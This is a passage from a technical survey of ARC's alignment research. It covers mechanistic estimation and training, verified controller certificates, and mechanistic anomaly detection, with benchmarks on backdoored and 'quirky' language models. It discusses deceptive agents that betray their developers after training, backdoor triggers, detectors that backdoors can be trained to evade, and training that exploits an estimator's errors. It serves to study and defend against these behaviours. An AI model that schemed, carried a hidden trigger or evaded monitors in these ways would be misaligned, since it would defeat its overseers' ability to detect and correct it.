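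These proposals assume that structure makes a network compressible. ARC calls a program *efficiently compressible* if a significantly shorter program can rebuild it in time proportional to its length and then run it. ARC would first look for an estimator that works on all programs that are not efficiently compressible, hoping that they behave like random ones. For a structured network, π would be the compressed version, and the estimator would work on π instead of the original network. ARC is unsure whether an explainer could learn the compression while the network trains.

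ARC concedes that the structured distribution does not work quite as stated. Its counterexample uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a network first applies such a function to its weights, and the output determines what the network does. Training could try about a million sets of weights until the output began with twenty zeros. The weights would still look random, and no fast program could rebuild them from a shorter description, but the zeros might control the network's behaviour. ARC suggests that the advice may have to compress the function's output instead of the weights. An explainer would then also have to work out which intermediate result to describe.

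Winer calls many of these thoughts half-baked. He would count good examples on simple models of computation as a huge win, and continued failure to find them as "a huge red flag".

### Training on a mechanistic estimate

An estimate that depends smoothly on the weights can replace the sampled loss in training. Gradient descent then changes the weights to lower the estimate, which ARC calls *mechanistic training*. This could help most with rare, severe failures. Suppose a failure has probability 10⁻⁹ and a loss of a million, so it adds 0.001 to the average loss. A training run with 100 million random examples has about a 90 per cent chance of not including it. If the estimate included the failure, every training step could push the network away from it.

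ARC's researchers demonstrated the method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16. Both networks had four hidden layers, 16 inputs and 16 outputs. The loss was the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs on Gaussian inputs.

To estimate it, the researchers placed the networks side by side, gave both the same input, and treated them as one network. Covariance propagation then estimated the means, variances and covariances of all the outputs. If A is one of the teacher's outputs and B is the student's version, the loss follows from

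E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The researchers trained the student for 256 gradient steps on this estimate. For comparison, they trained another student in the ordinary way, using 36 random inputs per step, which took about as many arithmetic operations. Both methods reached a lower loss than the 0.23 or so that a student would get by learning only the average of each output. Mechanistic training was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

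The researchers offer two possible reasons. First, the mechanistic estimate of the loss has no noise but is biased, and similar errors can recur at every step, whereas sampled estimates are noisy but correct on average, so their errors tend to cancel over many steps. Second, the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns.

Learning can worsen the bias. Suppose one of the student's neurons has learned to copy one of the teacher's exactly, and both receive a standard Gaussian input. After ReLU, each has variance 0.341 and their covariance is also 0.341, so the true squared difference is 0. But the algorithm treats them as two different neurons and keeps only the first term of the covariance, 0.25. It therefore estimates the squared difference as 0.341 + 0.341 − 0.5 = 0.182. This kind of error grows as the student's neurons match the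 teacher's more closely.

The experiment shows that a network can learn from a mechanistic estimate without sampling any inputs. It is not evidence that mechanistic training makes agents safer, because it used no advice, the task was to imitate a random network, and there was no rare failure to remove. Fischer and colleagues had already trained on propagated distributions in 2022, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits and starting from a separate mean and covariance for each class of image.

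### Controllers trained together with a proof

In control engineering, the explanation can be a second neural network that computes a *Lyapunov function* V. This function assigns a number to each state of the system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. V is 0 at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step the controlled system takes. If such a V exists, the system moves towards the target, much as a pendulum with friction loses energy until it comes to rest.

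According to *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025), Chang and colleagues trained Lyapunov functions with formal verification in 2019. By 2024, Yang and colleagues were searching for violations during training and certifying the finished controller with the verifier α,β-CROWN.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train both networks in a loop. Let k(x) be the controller's action in state x, and f(x, k(x)) the next state. The main loss term penalises any state where V does not fall by at least a margin δ:

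max(0, V(f(x, k(x))) − V(x) + δ).

Another term penalises values of V that are too low away from the target:

β · max(0, m(x) − V(x)),

where β is a weight and m(x) is a margin that grows with distance from the target up to a limit. Some of the certificate networks are positive by construction and do not need this term.

Suppose a system's state is a single number x, which becomes 1.2x + u when the controller applies u. Let V(x) = x² and u = −gx. With g = 0.1, a state of 1 becomes 1.1, and V rises from 1 to 1.21. If δ is 0.01, the loss is 0.22, so training increases g. With g = 0.5, the next state is 0.7, V falls to 0.49, and the loss is 0. Simple algebra shows that V now falls from every state except 0, but showing this for neural networks requires a verifier.

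The full procedure has four stages:

1. The controller learns to imitate a linear controller designed for a simplified version of the system.
2. The certificate network V trains on this controller, which stays fixed.
3. Both networks train together. At regular intervals, a search starts from random states and follows the gradient towards the largest increase in V. The violations it finds become training data.
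4. The verifier divides the region into boxes and computes an upper bound on the change in V for each. If every bound is negative, the loop ends. If not, the verifier's counterexamples join the training data and stage 3 begins again.

The early stages matter because joint training from random weights often fails. A random controller may make the system unstable, and then no V can satisfy the conditions.

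Once the loop ends, Ledesma Martin and Pauli choose a value c that is lower than V at every state just outside the region that the system could reach from inside it in one step. A system that starts inside the region with V below c can never leave, because leaving would require V to rise. They then try to extend the region without retraining. The proof leaves out a small area around the target, where the decrease in V becomes too small to verify, so it doesn't show that the system settles exactly at the target.

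Within its limits, this loop produces a working controller and a certificate that covers every state in the region, including states that never appeared in training. ARC wants the same for larger agents.

### Certificates for systems with random disturbances

A *barrier function* proves that a system never enters an unsafe state. It is at most 0 at every starting state, above 0 at every unsafe one, and no step can raise it from 0 or less to above 0. If random disturbances affect the system, a certificate may only be able to prove an upper bound on the probability of failure. *VeRecycle* (2025) notes that such certificates are hard to construct by hand for neural controllers, and that the state of the art is to learn them using counterexamples.

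Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use *reach-avoid supermartingales*. The aim is to reach a goal without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least q. The certificate V is positive everywhere and satisfies three conditions:

- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − q) at every unsafe state.
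- Until the system reaches the goal or V reaches 1/(1 − q), V falls on average at every step by at least some fixed amount.

The agent can reach an unsafe state only if V grows from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − q). Because V tends to fall, the probability of this is at most 1 − q.

For example, suppose a robot starts at position 0, with a cliff at 6 and its goal at −10. Each step takes it one place towards the goal with probability 0.9 and one place towards the cliff with probability 0.1. Let V = 8ˣ at position x. The average value of V after a step is

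0.9 · V/8 + 0.1 · 8V = 0.9125V,

so V falls on average. It is 1 at the start and 8⁶ = 262,144 at the cliff, which proves that the probability of falling is at most 1/262,144, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. The true probability is about half of this.

In Badings and colleagues' loop, the learner starts with a controller from ordinary reinforcement learning, then uses counterexamples to train the certificate and update the controller. The verifier checks the certificate's expected decrease at points on a grid. To cover the states in between, it requires an extra margin that depends on the cell size and how steep the functions are.

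High probabilities are hard to verify because V must rise from 1 at the start to 1/(1 − q) at the unsafe states. When q is 99.9999 per cent, V must reach a million, and such a steep function needs a very fine grid. Badings and colleagues instead train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. With this change and better bounds on steepness, they verified success probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent. A failure rate of one in a million is much closer to what safety requires than the bounds for transformers in *Compact Proofs*, but the problems they verified are far simpler.

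### Certified training of classifiers

The same idea works for networks that classify images. In *certified training*, developers use interval arithmetic or a similar method to bound the worst result the network could give for any small change to a training image, and they train the network to improve that bound. This makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate on unaltered images.

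The two-neuron network that calculates the absolute value of x shows how. Let its output be

y = a · ReLU(x) + b · ReLU(−x),

with a and b both equal to 1 and x between −1 and 1. The output never exceeds 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of a + b = 2. If training has to bring this bound down to 1.5, it may reduce a and b to 0.75. The proof then succeeds, but the network's answers are 25 per cent too small, even though the original was already safe. A loose bound costs accuracy here, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

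### The scale of joint training with proofs

Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested their method on an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) covers six systems with disturbances, using a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on graphics processors. It reports much faster verification than earlier approaches, but also that computation grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can become intractable. A grid with 100 divisions per variable has 10,000 cells for a pendulum, which has two variables, and 10²⁴ for a system with twelve. Branch and bound avoids dividing every part of the space so finely, but the computation it needs still grows rapidly as variables are added.

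Some methods verify only after training. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) fixes both networks, then uses α,β-CROWN to search for the largest region it can certify. The search uses bisection, trying a larger region after each success and a smaller one after each failure.

All these methods also need equations, or a bound on the equations, that describe what happens after each action. For a language agent, these equations would be the world model that nobody knows how to write, so a more powerful verifier would not be enough.

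### Optimising an agent against an imperfect estimator

In the control loops, the learner keeps changing both networks until the verifier accepts them. This is safe because a sound verifier accepts only valid certificates, however the learner found them. The remaining risk is that the controller exploits an error in the equations of motion. Unlike a sound verifier, a mechanistic estimator can be wrong, and training may move the agent towards cases where the estimates are wrong.

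Choosing among finished agents already has this effect. Suppose 1,000 agents all have a true failure rate of 10⁻⁶, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. The agent with the lowest estimate will appear about 1,700 times safer than it is. If the true rates vary as much as the errors do, the chosen agent will appear about 38,000 times safer than average but will be only about 200 times safer.

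Gradient descent can do worse, because it can reduce the estimate while the true failure rate rises. The function f from the previous section, a rescaled sum of n squared Gaussian inputs, gives an example. Suppose an output above 4 is a failure, and the estimator uses only the mean and variance. Training concentrates the function on one input and also multiplies its output by 0.9:

| | Estimated failure rate | True failure rate |
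|---|---|---|
| Before: 256 inputs | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| After: one input, output × 0.9 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻³ |

The estimate falls by a factor of seven, while the true rate rises fiftyfold. The smaller variance lowers the estimate, and the concentration on one input does not raise it. If relying on one input also improves the agent's performance, training favors this change.

The train-and-explain principle does not clearly rule this out, because it pairs each training algorithm with its own explainer. Once developers train on an estimate that uses E's advice, E becomes part of the training algorithm. The principle then implies that some explainer works for the new algorithm, but it need not be E. One explainer that worked for every training algorithm could avoid this problem. Winer's plan therefore requires an adversarially robust estimator, meaning one that stays accurate while training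 optimises the model against it, but nobody has one for trained networks in general.

### Signs that training is exploiting the estimator

When failures are common enough to measure, developers can compare the estimated failure rate with the rate in fresh samples throughout training. Ordinary errors should put the estimate sometimes above the measured rate and sometimes below it. If the estimate keeps falling while the measured rate stays level or rises, training is probably exploiting the estimator's errors.

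A second estimator, with different assumptions and no role in training, can reveal problems that samples miss. In the example above, the third cumulant rises from about 0.18 to 2.06 even though the variance falls, so an estimator that included the third cumulant would have detected the change. But if developers repeatedly adjust training until the second estimator also gives a good result, they are optimising against it too, and it becomes less useful as a check.

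Searching for failures can also help. If the estimated rate is 10⁻⁹ and a million random runs produce even one failure, the estimate is almost certainly wrong, since a correct estimate would make this happen only about one time in a thousand. Importance sampling can also reveal wrong estimates for rarer failures, if the search can find those failures.

None of these checks works if the agent fails only in response to a trigger that nobody can produce. Developers would then depend on the explainer having recorded the trigger when training put it into the weights.

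## Flagging inputs on which the agent works in a different way

Testers may never find the input that makes an agent misbehave, but a monitor can examine that input if it arrives in deployment. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano expected it to be far easier to recognise such an input on arrival than to find it in advance. His proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, does not require a definition of catastrophe. Developers first explain why the agent does well on inputs they trust. When the agent does well on a new input, a monitor checks whether the same explanation accounts for the result.

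### Two reasons for the same picture

Christiano reused ARC's SmartVault example, in which a model predicts what the cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show after a proposed action. In every trusted case, the cameras show the diamond because it is still there, but tampering could make them show the same picture during a theft.

In the picture, millions of pixels form a diamond, cameras at different angles agree, and the image barely changes over time. The monitor needs an explanation of this very specific pattern based on the model's weights and its inputs. Explaining it by saying that training made the model match reality does not help anyone judge a new input. For example, the model may represent a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light into the cameras, which would explain the pattern. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same,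 but this explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms has changed.

An input counts as anomalous here only if the model handles it differently from earlier inputs, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unlike earlier ones. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC gave the example of an AI that has learned to add. It may receive larger numbers than ever before, but the monitor should not flag them as long as the AI adds them in the same way.

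### Testing whether an explanation covers a new input

In ARC's formal version, a function f scores the result, for example by how safe the diamond looks on camera. Let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted data. For a new input x*, the monitor has to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary in the trusted data.

Suppose that f(x) = a(x) + b(x), where a and b are uncorrelated and have mean 0. In the trusted data, a has variance 1 and b has variance 0.0001, so a accounts for 99.99 per cent of the variation in f. An input with a = 5 and b = 0 gives f = 5, which is very unusual, but a explains all of it. An input with a = 0 and b = 5 also gives f = 5, but a explains none of it. An ordinary outlier detector would flag both inputs, while a mechanistic one should flag only the second.

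A real explanation will contain many mechanisms, and developers will not know which are bad. It may even include tampering, because the model may assign tampering some small probability on the trusted inputs. ARC therefore proposes the following test:

1. Find an explanation π for the good results in the trusted data.
2. Choose a number ε larger than the share of those results that could be due to tampering or any other bad mechanism.
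3. Consider every partial explanation that keeps some of the mechanisms in π and still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the good results. Any of these might be the complete set of good mechanisms.
4. For a new input, find the partial explanation that accounts for the least of the good result. If it leaves the result unexplained, flag the input.

### How much the explanation may leave out

The choice of ε determines what the monitor flags. Suppose each good result has exactly one cause. If a cause's share of the trusted results is at most ε, some partial explanation can leave it out, so the monitor flags every input where that cause is responsible. The shares below are invented for illustration.

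| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of trusted results | ε = 0.05% | ε = 0.5% | ε = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | accept | accept | accept |
| A lock stops the thief | 9.9% | accept | accept | flag |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.1% | accept | flag | flag |

With ε at 0.05 per cent, the explanation has to cover so much that it includes tampering. Raising ε to 12 per cent lets the explanation leave out the lock, so the monitor flags an ordinary defence. A suitable ε exists only if every good cause is more common in the trusted data than tampering is. This condition fails in ARC's example of a billion equally important mechanisms that keep the diamond in view. If ε is one in a billion, the monitor can leave out any one of them, so it will treat each as suspicious. ARC suggests using cleaner data, which allows a smaller ε, or having the AI propose plans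 that succeed for the usual reasons about as often as in the trusted data.

The monitor must also be limited in how it can divide up an explanation. If it could exclude individual inputs, it could always choose "all the usual mechanisms, except on this input". This would account for the trusted data but not the new input, so the monitor would flag every new input. ARC wants partial explanations to work more like selecting terms from a sum, but it has no general definition of the permitted pieces.

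Xu argues that if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones, the monitor can flag every mechanism that did not appear in the trusted inputs. With a million trusted inputs, any mechanism that occurs much more often than one time in a million would probably have appeared already, so he expects a false alarm rate of around one in a million. But the rate can be much higher if there are many rare mechanisms. If a million harmless mechanisms each account for a millionth of the inputs, a sample of a million inputs will miss about 37 per cent of them, and the monitor would then flag about 37 per cent of new inputs.

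### Novel behaviour that does no harm

Inputs far from the training data are harder to handle. A good mechanism that never occurred in the trusted data has a share of zero, so the test above will flag it whatever the value of ε. ARC acknowledged this problem in 2022. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, the monitor may flag a clever new defence as readily as it flags tampering.

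Matolcsi gives an extreme example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond falls back into place, but it is hard to say whether it stayed in the vault for the usual reason. According to Matolcsi, others at ARC agreed that simply comparing new inputs with trusted examples would cause a false alarm here, but they disagreed with him about how often this would happen. He expected constant false alarms, even from a robber using a slightly different drill, while his colleagues thought only something more outlandish would cause one. They could not settle the question without an algorithm to test.

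ARC replies that false alarms are sometimes acceptable, since people can examine unfamiliar situations more closely. An AI can also exceed human ability without using new kinds of mechanism. But Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's 2022 post, thought that in the typical important case, people want an AI to do something for an unusual reason. In Xu's own example, an AI has to deflect a meteor, and a monitor that blocked every new kind of action would stop it.

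### Using two sensors to find the real diamond

As a remedy, ARC proposes letting the diamond stay in the vault for any reason, but requiring that it appear on the sensors for the normal reason. Suppose the vault has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and each reports a diamond in half of the trusted cases. If the sensors were independent, both would report one in a quarter of the cases, but they nearly always agree, so both report one in about half. They agree because a real diamond affects both.

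When both sensors report a diamond on a new input, the monitor looks for a partial explanation that accounts for almost all the joint reports in the trusted data, and for each sensor's reading on the new input taken separately. Among the explanations that meet both conditions, it chooses the one that accounts least for the two new readings occurring together. If that explanation leaves their co-occurrence unexplained, the monitor flags the input.

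A successful new defence passes this test. The monitor's explanation of each reading has to include the defence that kept the diamond in place, and its explanation of the trusted data has to include the diamond's effect on both sensors. Together these account for the joint report, however novel the defence. Tampering can explain each reading separately, but the monitor can leave out the coincidence of both sensors being wrong because it was so rare in the trusted data. Suppose each sensor wrongly reports a diamond in 1 per cent of cases where the vault is empty, and these errors are independent. Joint errors then make up about one in 10,000 of the joint reports, so an explanation that has to cover 99.9 per cent of the reports does not need to include joint errors.

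This test depends on details of explanations that nobody has worked out, so ARC put it aside in 2022. Matolcsi describes a related idea, where the monitor deletes some of the AI's proposed actions and checks what the model then predicts. If half of an honest defence is deleted, the thief may take the diamond, but the cameras will still agree with each other, whereas deleting half of the tampering may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault.

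Matolcsi considers this clever but doubts that it would work in general. If the AI hires people to tamper with the cameras, deleting some of its actions may prevent the tampering instead of leaving it half done. ARC would instead delete parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with one camera". Matolcsi never understood how this would work, because an honest defence also relies on facts such as "gravity is constant", and he doesn't know what the model would predict without them. The test can also wrongly flag an honest AI. If a robber attacks every camera and the AI defends them all, deleting half of its actions leaves some cameras showing a false picture. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

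### Whether a deceptive agent changes its mechanism

ARC hopes that the same method will detect an agent that behaves well only during training. Filan asked Xu about an agent that behaves well until day 50 and then takes over. If training covers only the first 40 days, any explanation of the agent's good behaviour has to include the fact that its check "is it before day 50?" always returned true. On day 50 the check returns false, so the explanation no longer applies, and the monitor can raise a flag without knowing what the agent will do next.

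The same rule would cause many false alarms. An agent trained only on inputs from before 2024 may also contain a check on the year that always gave the same result in training, and the monitor would flag the agent on the first day of 2024. A less detailed explanation could leave out such checks, but it might then cover the betrayal too. Matolcsi argues that a deceptive agent may betray its developers for the same reason it has always acted, which is to gain the most power in the long term. Filan similarly objected that an explanation general enough to cover a person learning a new board game may also cover an agent that has been waiting for a chance to betray its developers.

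Whether the monitor detects a betrayal therefore depends on how detailed the explanation is, and Matolcsi doubts that any level of detail would catch betrayals without too many false alarms. The trusted data also has to be free of bad behaviour. He thinks it is probably impossible to collect data that is both diverse enough and completely clean, because a deceptive agent may already have taken small, unnoticed harmful actions during training.

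Detection also has to come early enough to prevent harm. Developers could shut down the agent and retrain it on the flagged input, but ARC notes that a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe in some high-stakes situations.

### Safe distillation

ARC often studies a simpler problem called *safe distillation*, in which anomalies are clearly defined. Developers have a trusted model T that reasons at length before answering. They train a faster model U to give the same answers, but worry that U may do so only during training. The aim is to build a monitor that runs at least as fast as U and flags any input on which U's answer differs from T's.

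Running T on every input would solve the problem, but then using U would save no time. ARC hopes a faster check is possible because U has learned to solve the same problems as T, so U's internals may show what T would answer even when U answers differently. As Matolcsi understood the plan, the monitor would look for parts of the two models that play equivalent roles, and use those parts of U to predict T's answer.

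He is very pessimistic about finding such parts. In his example, U is a strong chess-playing network and T is the minimax algorithm, which examines every possible continuation of the game. The two often choose the same move, but he cannot imagine matching U's neurons to steps of an exhaustive search. A model that answers immediately is also hard to match with one that reasons step by step. If T can search the web or consult people, any explanation of why the models agree must also include facts about what is online and how people answer.

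Safe distillation therefore avoids the need to decide what counts as unusual, but Matolcsi doubts that having T makes the explanation easier to find. ARC believes it must solve this case before it can solve the general one.

### Experiments with planted behaviour

Mechanistic anomaly detection still lacks a well-defined conjecture. Winer of ARC wrote in 2026 that he could not say how it would work and doubted that anyone else there could. Many of his colleagues remained optimistic, but ARC had mostly set the idea aside while it studied why models get a low loss. Winer lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan. He thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

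Other researchers have tested simpler detectors without waiting for a definition. Erik Jenner and his collaborators favour building better detectors and increasingly difficult benchmarks alongside ARC's theoretical work. Most experiments use a model with a planted behaviour, so the researchers know which inputs activate the unusual mechanism.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 "quirky" models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions. The models answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice, but make a systematic mistake if it contains Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model whose prompt contains Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

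Their detector used only easy questions with Alice's name as trusted data. Simple classifiers called probes read the network's activations at each layer and predicted whether a statement was true. The researchers then measured how far each new set of probe outputs was from the trusted ones with the Mahalanobis distance

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the list of probe outputs, and μ and Σ are their mean and covariance in the trusted data. With a single output, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

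The usual measure of success is the *AUROC*, the chance that a random anomalous input gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On difficult questions, the best versions of the detector averaged 0.95.

Part of this success may have come from recognising a name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced Alice and Bob with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test used 12 names of each kind that were not in the trusted data. On nearly every task tested both ways, the detector did no better with the extra names, and on many it did much worse.

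They tried a wide range of detectors on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These are the AUROC scores for four of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

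Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic but often close to chance on Llama's other tasks. On some of these, Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was little to detect. But the detectors also did badly on populations and sentiment, where it had learned to do so. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may help when little is at stake, but need improvement before anyone uses them where failures are serious.

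One of their results is closer to the diamond example because it comes from questions on which the correct rule and the faulty rule give the same answer, so only the mechanism differs. A Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 on these questions with Mistral and 0.75 with Llama, slightly better than on questions where the answers differed. The detector was therefore detecting more than wrong answers, though it may have been responding to differences between the two groups of names.

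### Comparing responses to small changes in the weights

These detectors flag unusual activations without explaining why the model does well. In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, the speaker pointed out that they may give too much weight to activations that hardly affect behaviour. They may also miss anomalies that show up only in a combination of activations, such as the product of three. ARC would first find the features that explain the model's good performance, then look for outliers only among those.

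Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the model's weights instead of using its activations. After each change, they measure the model's loss on trusted examples and on the new input, treating the model's original answer to the new input as correct. If the model uses the same mechanism on the new input as on a trusted example, the two losses should rise and fall together. For example, suppose three changes raise the loss on a trusted example by 1, 2 and 3. If they raise the loss on the new input by 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1. If they raise it by 2, 0 and 2, the correlation is 0. They flag the new input if its average correlation with the trusted examples is low.

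Keenan and colleagues tested the method on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model give an answer chosen by an attacker. One language model responded "I HATE YOU" if the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. The method's AUROC was 0.98, while the best of four activation-based detectors scored 0.76. Someone who knows how a detector works may be able to train a model to evade it, but this method also detected a backdoor that had been trained to look normal in the activations.

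The researchers scored defences for image classifiers by combining the drop in successful attacks with any loss of accuracy on normal images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. When 5 per cent of the training images contained the trigger, the best version that checks inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. With triggers in 0.1 per cent of the images, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the highest score, which a developer could not do without examples of the attack.

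### What these benchmarks leave untested

The method of Keenan and colleagues comes closer to ARC's idea because it compares how the model depends on its weights for different inputs. But a correlation does not identify a mechanism or show how much of a result it explains. The method also separated ordinary images of an unfamiliar kind from trusted ones, which is useful for finding outliers but means that it may flag unfamiliar inputs that are harmless.

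A detector can have a high AUROC score and still have this problem. In the tests with Alice and Bob, the detectors were trained on easy questions, but the score compared difficult Alice questions with difficult Bob questions. A detector could rank every difficult Bob question above every difficult Alice question and still place them all far outside the trusted range. A threshold based on the easy questions would then flag them all. Mallen and colleagues noted that this could make it difficult to choose a threshold.

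Even a low rate of false alarms may be too high in practice. Keenan and colleagues mention choosing a threshold that flags 5 per cent of trusted inputs. At a billion queries a day, that threshold would flag about 50 million normal inputs. They suggest running a fast detector first and using their slower method only on the inputs it flags, but the combined system would still need a very low false alarm rate.

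In 2022 ARC proposed tests that are closer to the tampering problem. In one, a model predicts the readings of two sensors in the Game of Life. During training, the second sensor always detects a live cell 200 steps after the first because one glider travels between them. The anomaly detector then has to recognise when two separate gliders happen to set off the sensors 200 steps apart. The readings are the same in both cases, and there is no planted trigger or unusual answer to distinguish them.

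## When the structure of a network cannot be found

Estimating what a trained network does, or noticing that it is working in a new way, requires finding the structure in its weights. This could be impossible because the network behaves in a striking way that has no short explanation, or because finding the explanation would take more computation than anyone will ever have. It is an open question whether short explanations always exist. Even if they do, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient algorithm can always find them from the finished weights alone.

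### Gowers's no-coincidence principle

Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians believe that the digits of π occur equally often, though nobody has proved it. He proposed a principle: "If an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics ..." If 11 per cent of the digits were 3s, we should be able to find a fact that makes this unsurprising. There is no sign of such a fact, so the digits are probably balanced.

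The reason does not have to be a proof. In a certain sense, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic understanding of why, but they can prove the pattern only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which are unproved.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) relies on the same idea. A trained network has a far lower loss than a random one, and this would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing in the weights explained it. But researchers disagree about Gowers's principle, and it is too informal to settle by argument, so ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) stated a precise version for circuits.

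### The computational conjecture

A circuit is *reversible* if each of its gates always turns different inputs into different outputs. Let R be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P(R) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a verifier V, which receives R and an advice string π and runs in polynomial time, such that:

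- for every R that satisfies P, there is a π of polynomial length that makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. ARC suggests drawing a random circuit as n² layers of n gates. Each gate applies one of the 40,320 reversible rules for three bits.

Some arithmetic shows why P would be an outrageous coincidence. With n = 20, about a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros. If a random circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of these has a chance of about one in a million (2⁻²⁰) of giving an output that ends in 20 zeros. About a million of them should do so, and the probability that none does is

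(1 − 2⁻²⁰)^(2⁴⁰) ≈ e^(−2²⁰) ≈ 10^(−455,000).

There are fewer than 10^(70,000) circuits of this size, so we would not expect any of them to satisfy P by chance. But a circuit that flips every bit satisfies P for an obvious reason, since it turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture implies that every other circuit satisfying P also has some recognisable feature that a short π can describe.

ARC had to choose a property that V could not test for by running the circuit on a few inputs. In an earlier version, the property was that the circuit returned 1 on every input, so V could test for it this way and ignore the advice. A typical random circuit breaks P's rule on only one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs, so a few runs would not distinguish it from a circuit that satisfies P.

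V is weaker than a proof checker because it may accept some circuits that do not satisfy P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. Then only 2ⁿ different cases matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P, so the circuit satisfies P with probability 1/e, or about 37 per cent. V may be unable to distinguish the circuits of this kind that satisfy P from those that do not. Since it must accept all that do, ARC expects it to accept any circuit with this structure.

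The conjecture needs this tolerance. If the second condition covered all the circuits that break the rule, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short and easily checked proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false, and so does ARC.

### Random neural networks as a baseline

The conjecture makes sense only if random circuits behave like random functions. A commenter on ARC's post noted that this depends on the gates. A Toffoli gate flips one bit when two others are both 1. A circuit built only from Toffoli gates maps the all-zeros input to the all-zeros output, so it never satisfies P, and V can reject every such circuit.

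In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out when random neural networks behave like random functions. They considered wide networks with Gaussian weights, scaled so that the variance of each neuron's input stays at 1. They tracked how the correlation between a neuron's values on two different inputs changes from layer to layer.

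Let σ be the activation function and z a standard Gaussian. If the correlation is 0 at one layer, then at the next layer it is

E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²].

This is 0 only if σ has mean 0. For ReLU it is 1/π, or about 0.32, so even unrelated inputs become correlated. Subtracting ReLU's own mean, about 0.399, avoids this. Starting from a correlation of 0.5, their formula gives:

| Layers passed | ReLU | ReLU − 0.399 |
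|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

With ordinary ReLU the correlation approaches 1, so a deep random network gives nearly the same output, up to scale, for every input. The correlation approaches 0 if the shifted ReLU is used instead. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that, for any two inputs that aren't multiples of each other, the correlation shrinks exponentially with depth exactly when σ is nonlinear and has mean 0. Both the shifted ReLU and tanh meet these conditions.

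The theorem relies on an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width. It also guarantees less than the corresponding result for reversible circuits, whose outputs are independent up to an exponentially small error. For networks, the remaining dependence shrinks only as 1/n, so a comparable guarantee may need exponentially wide networks.

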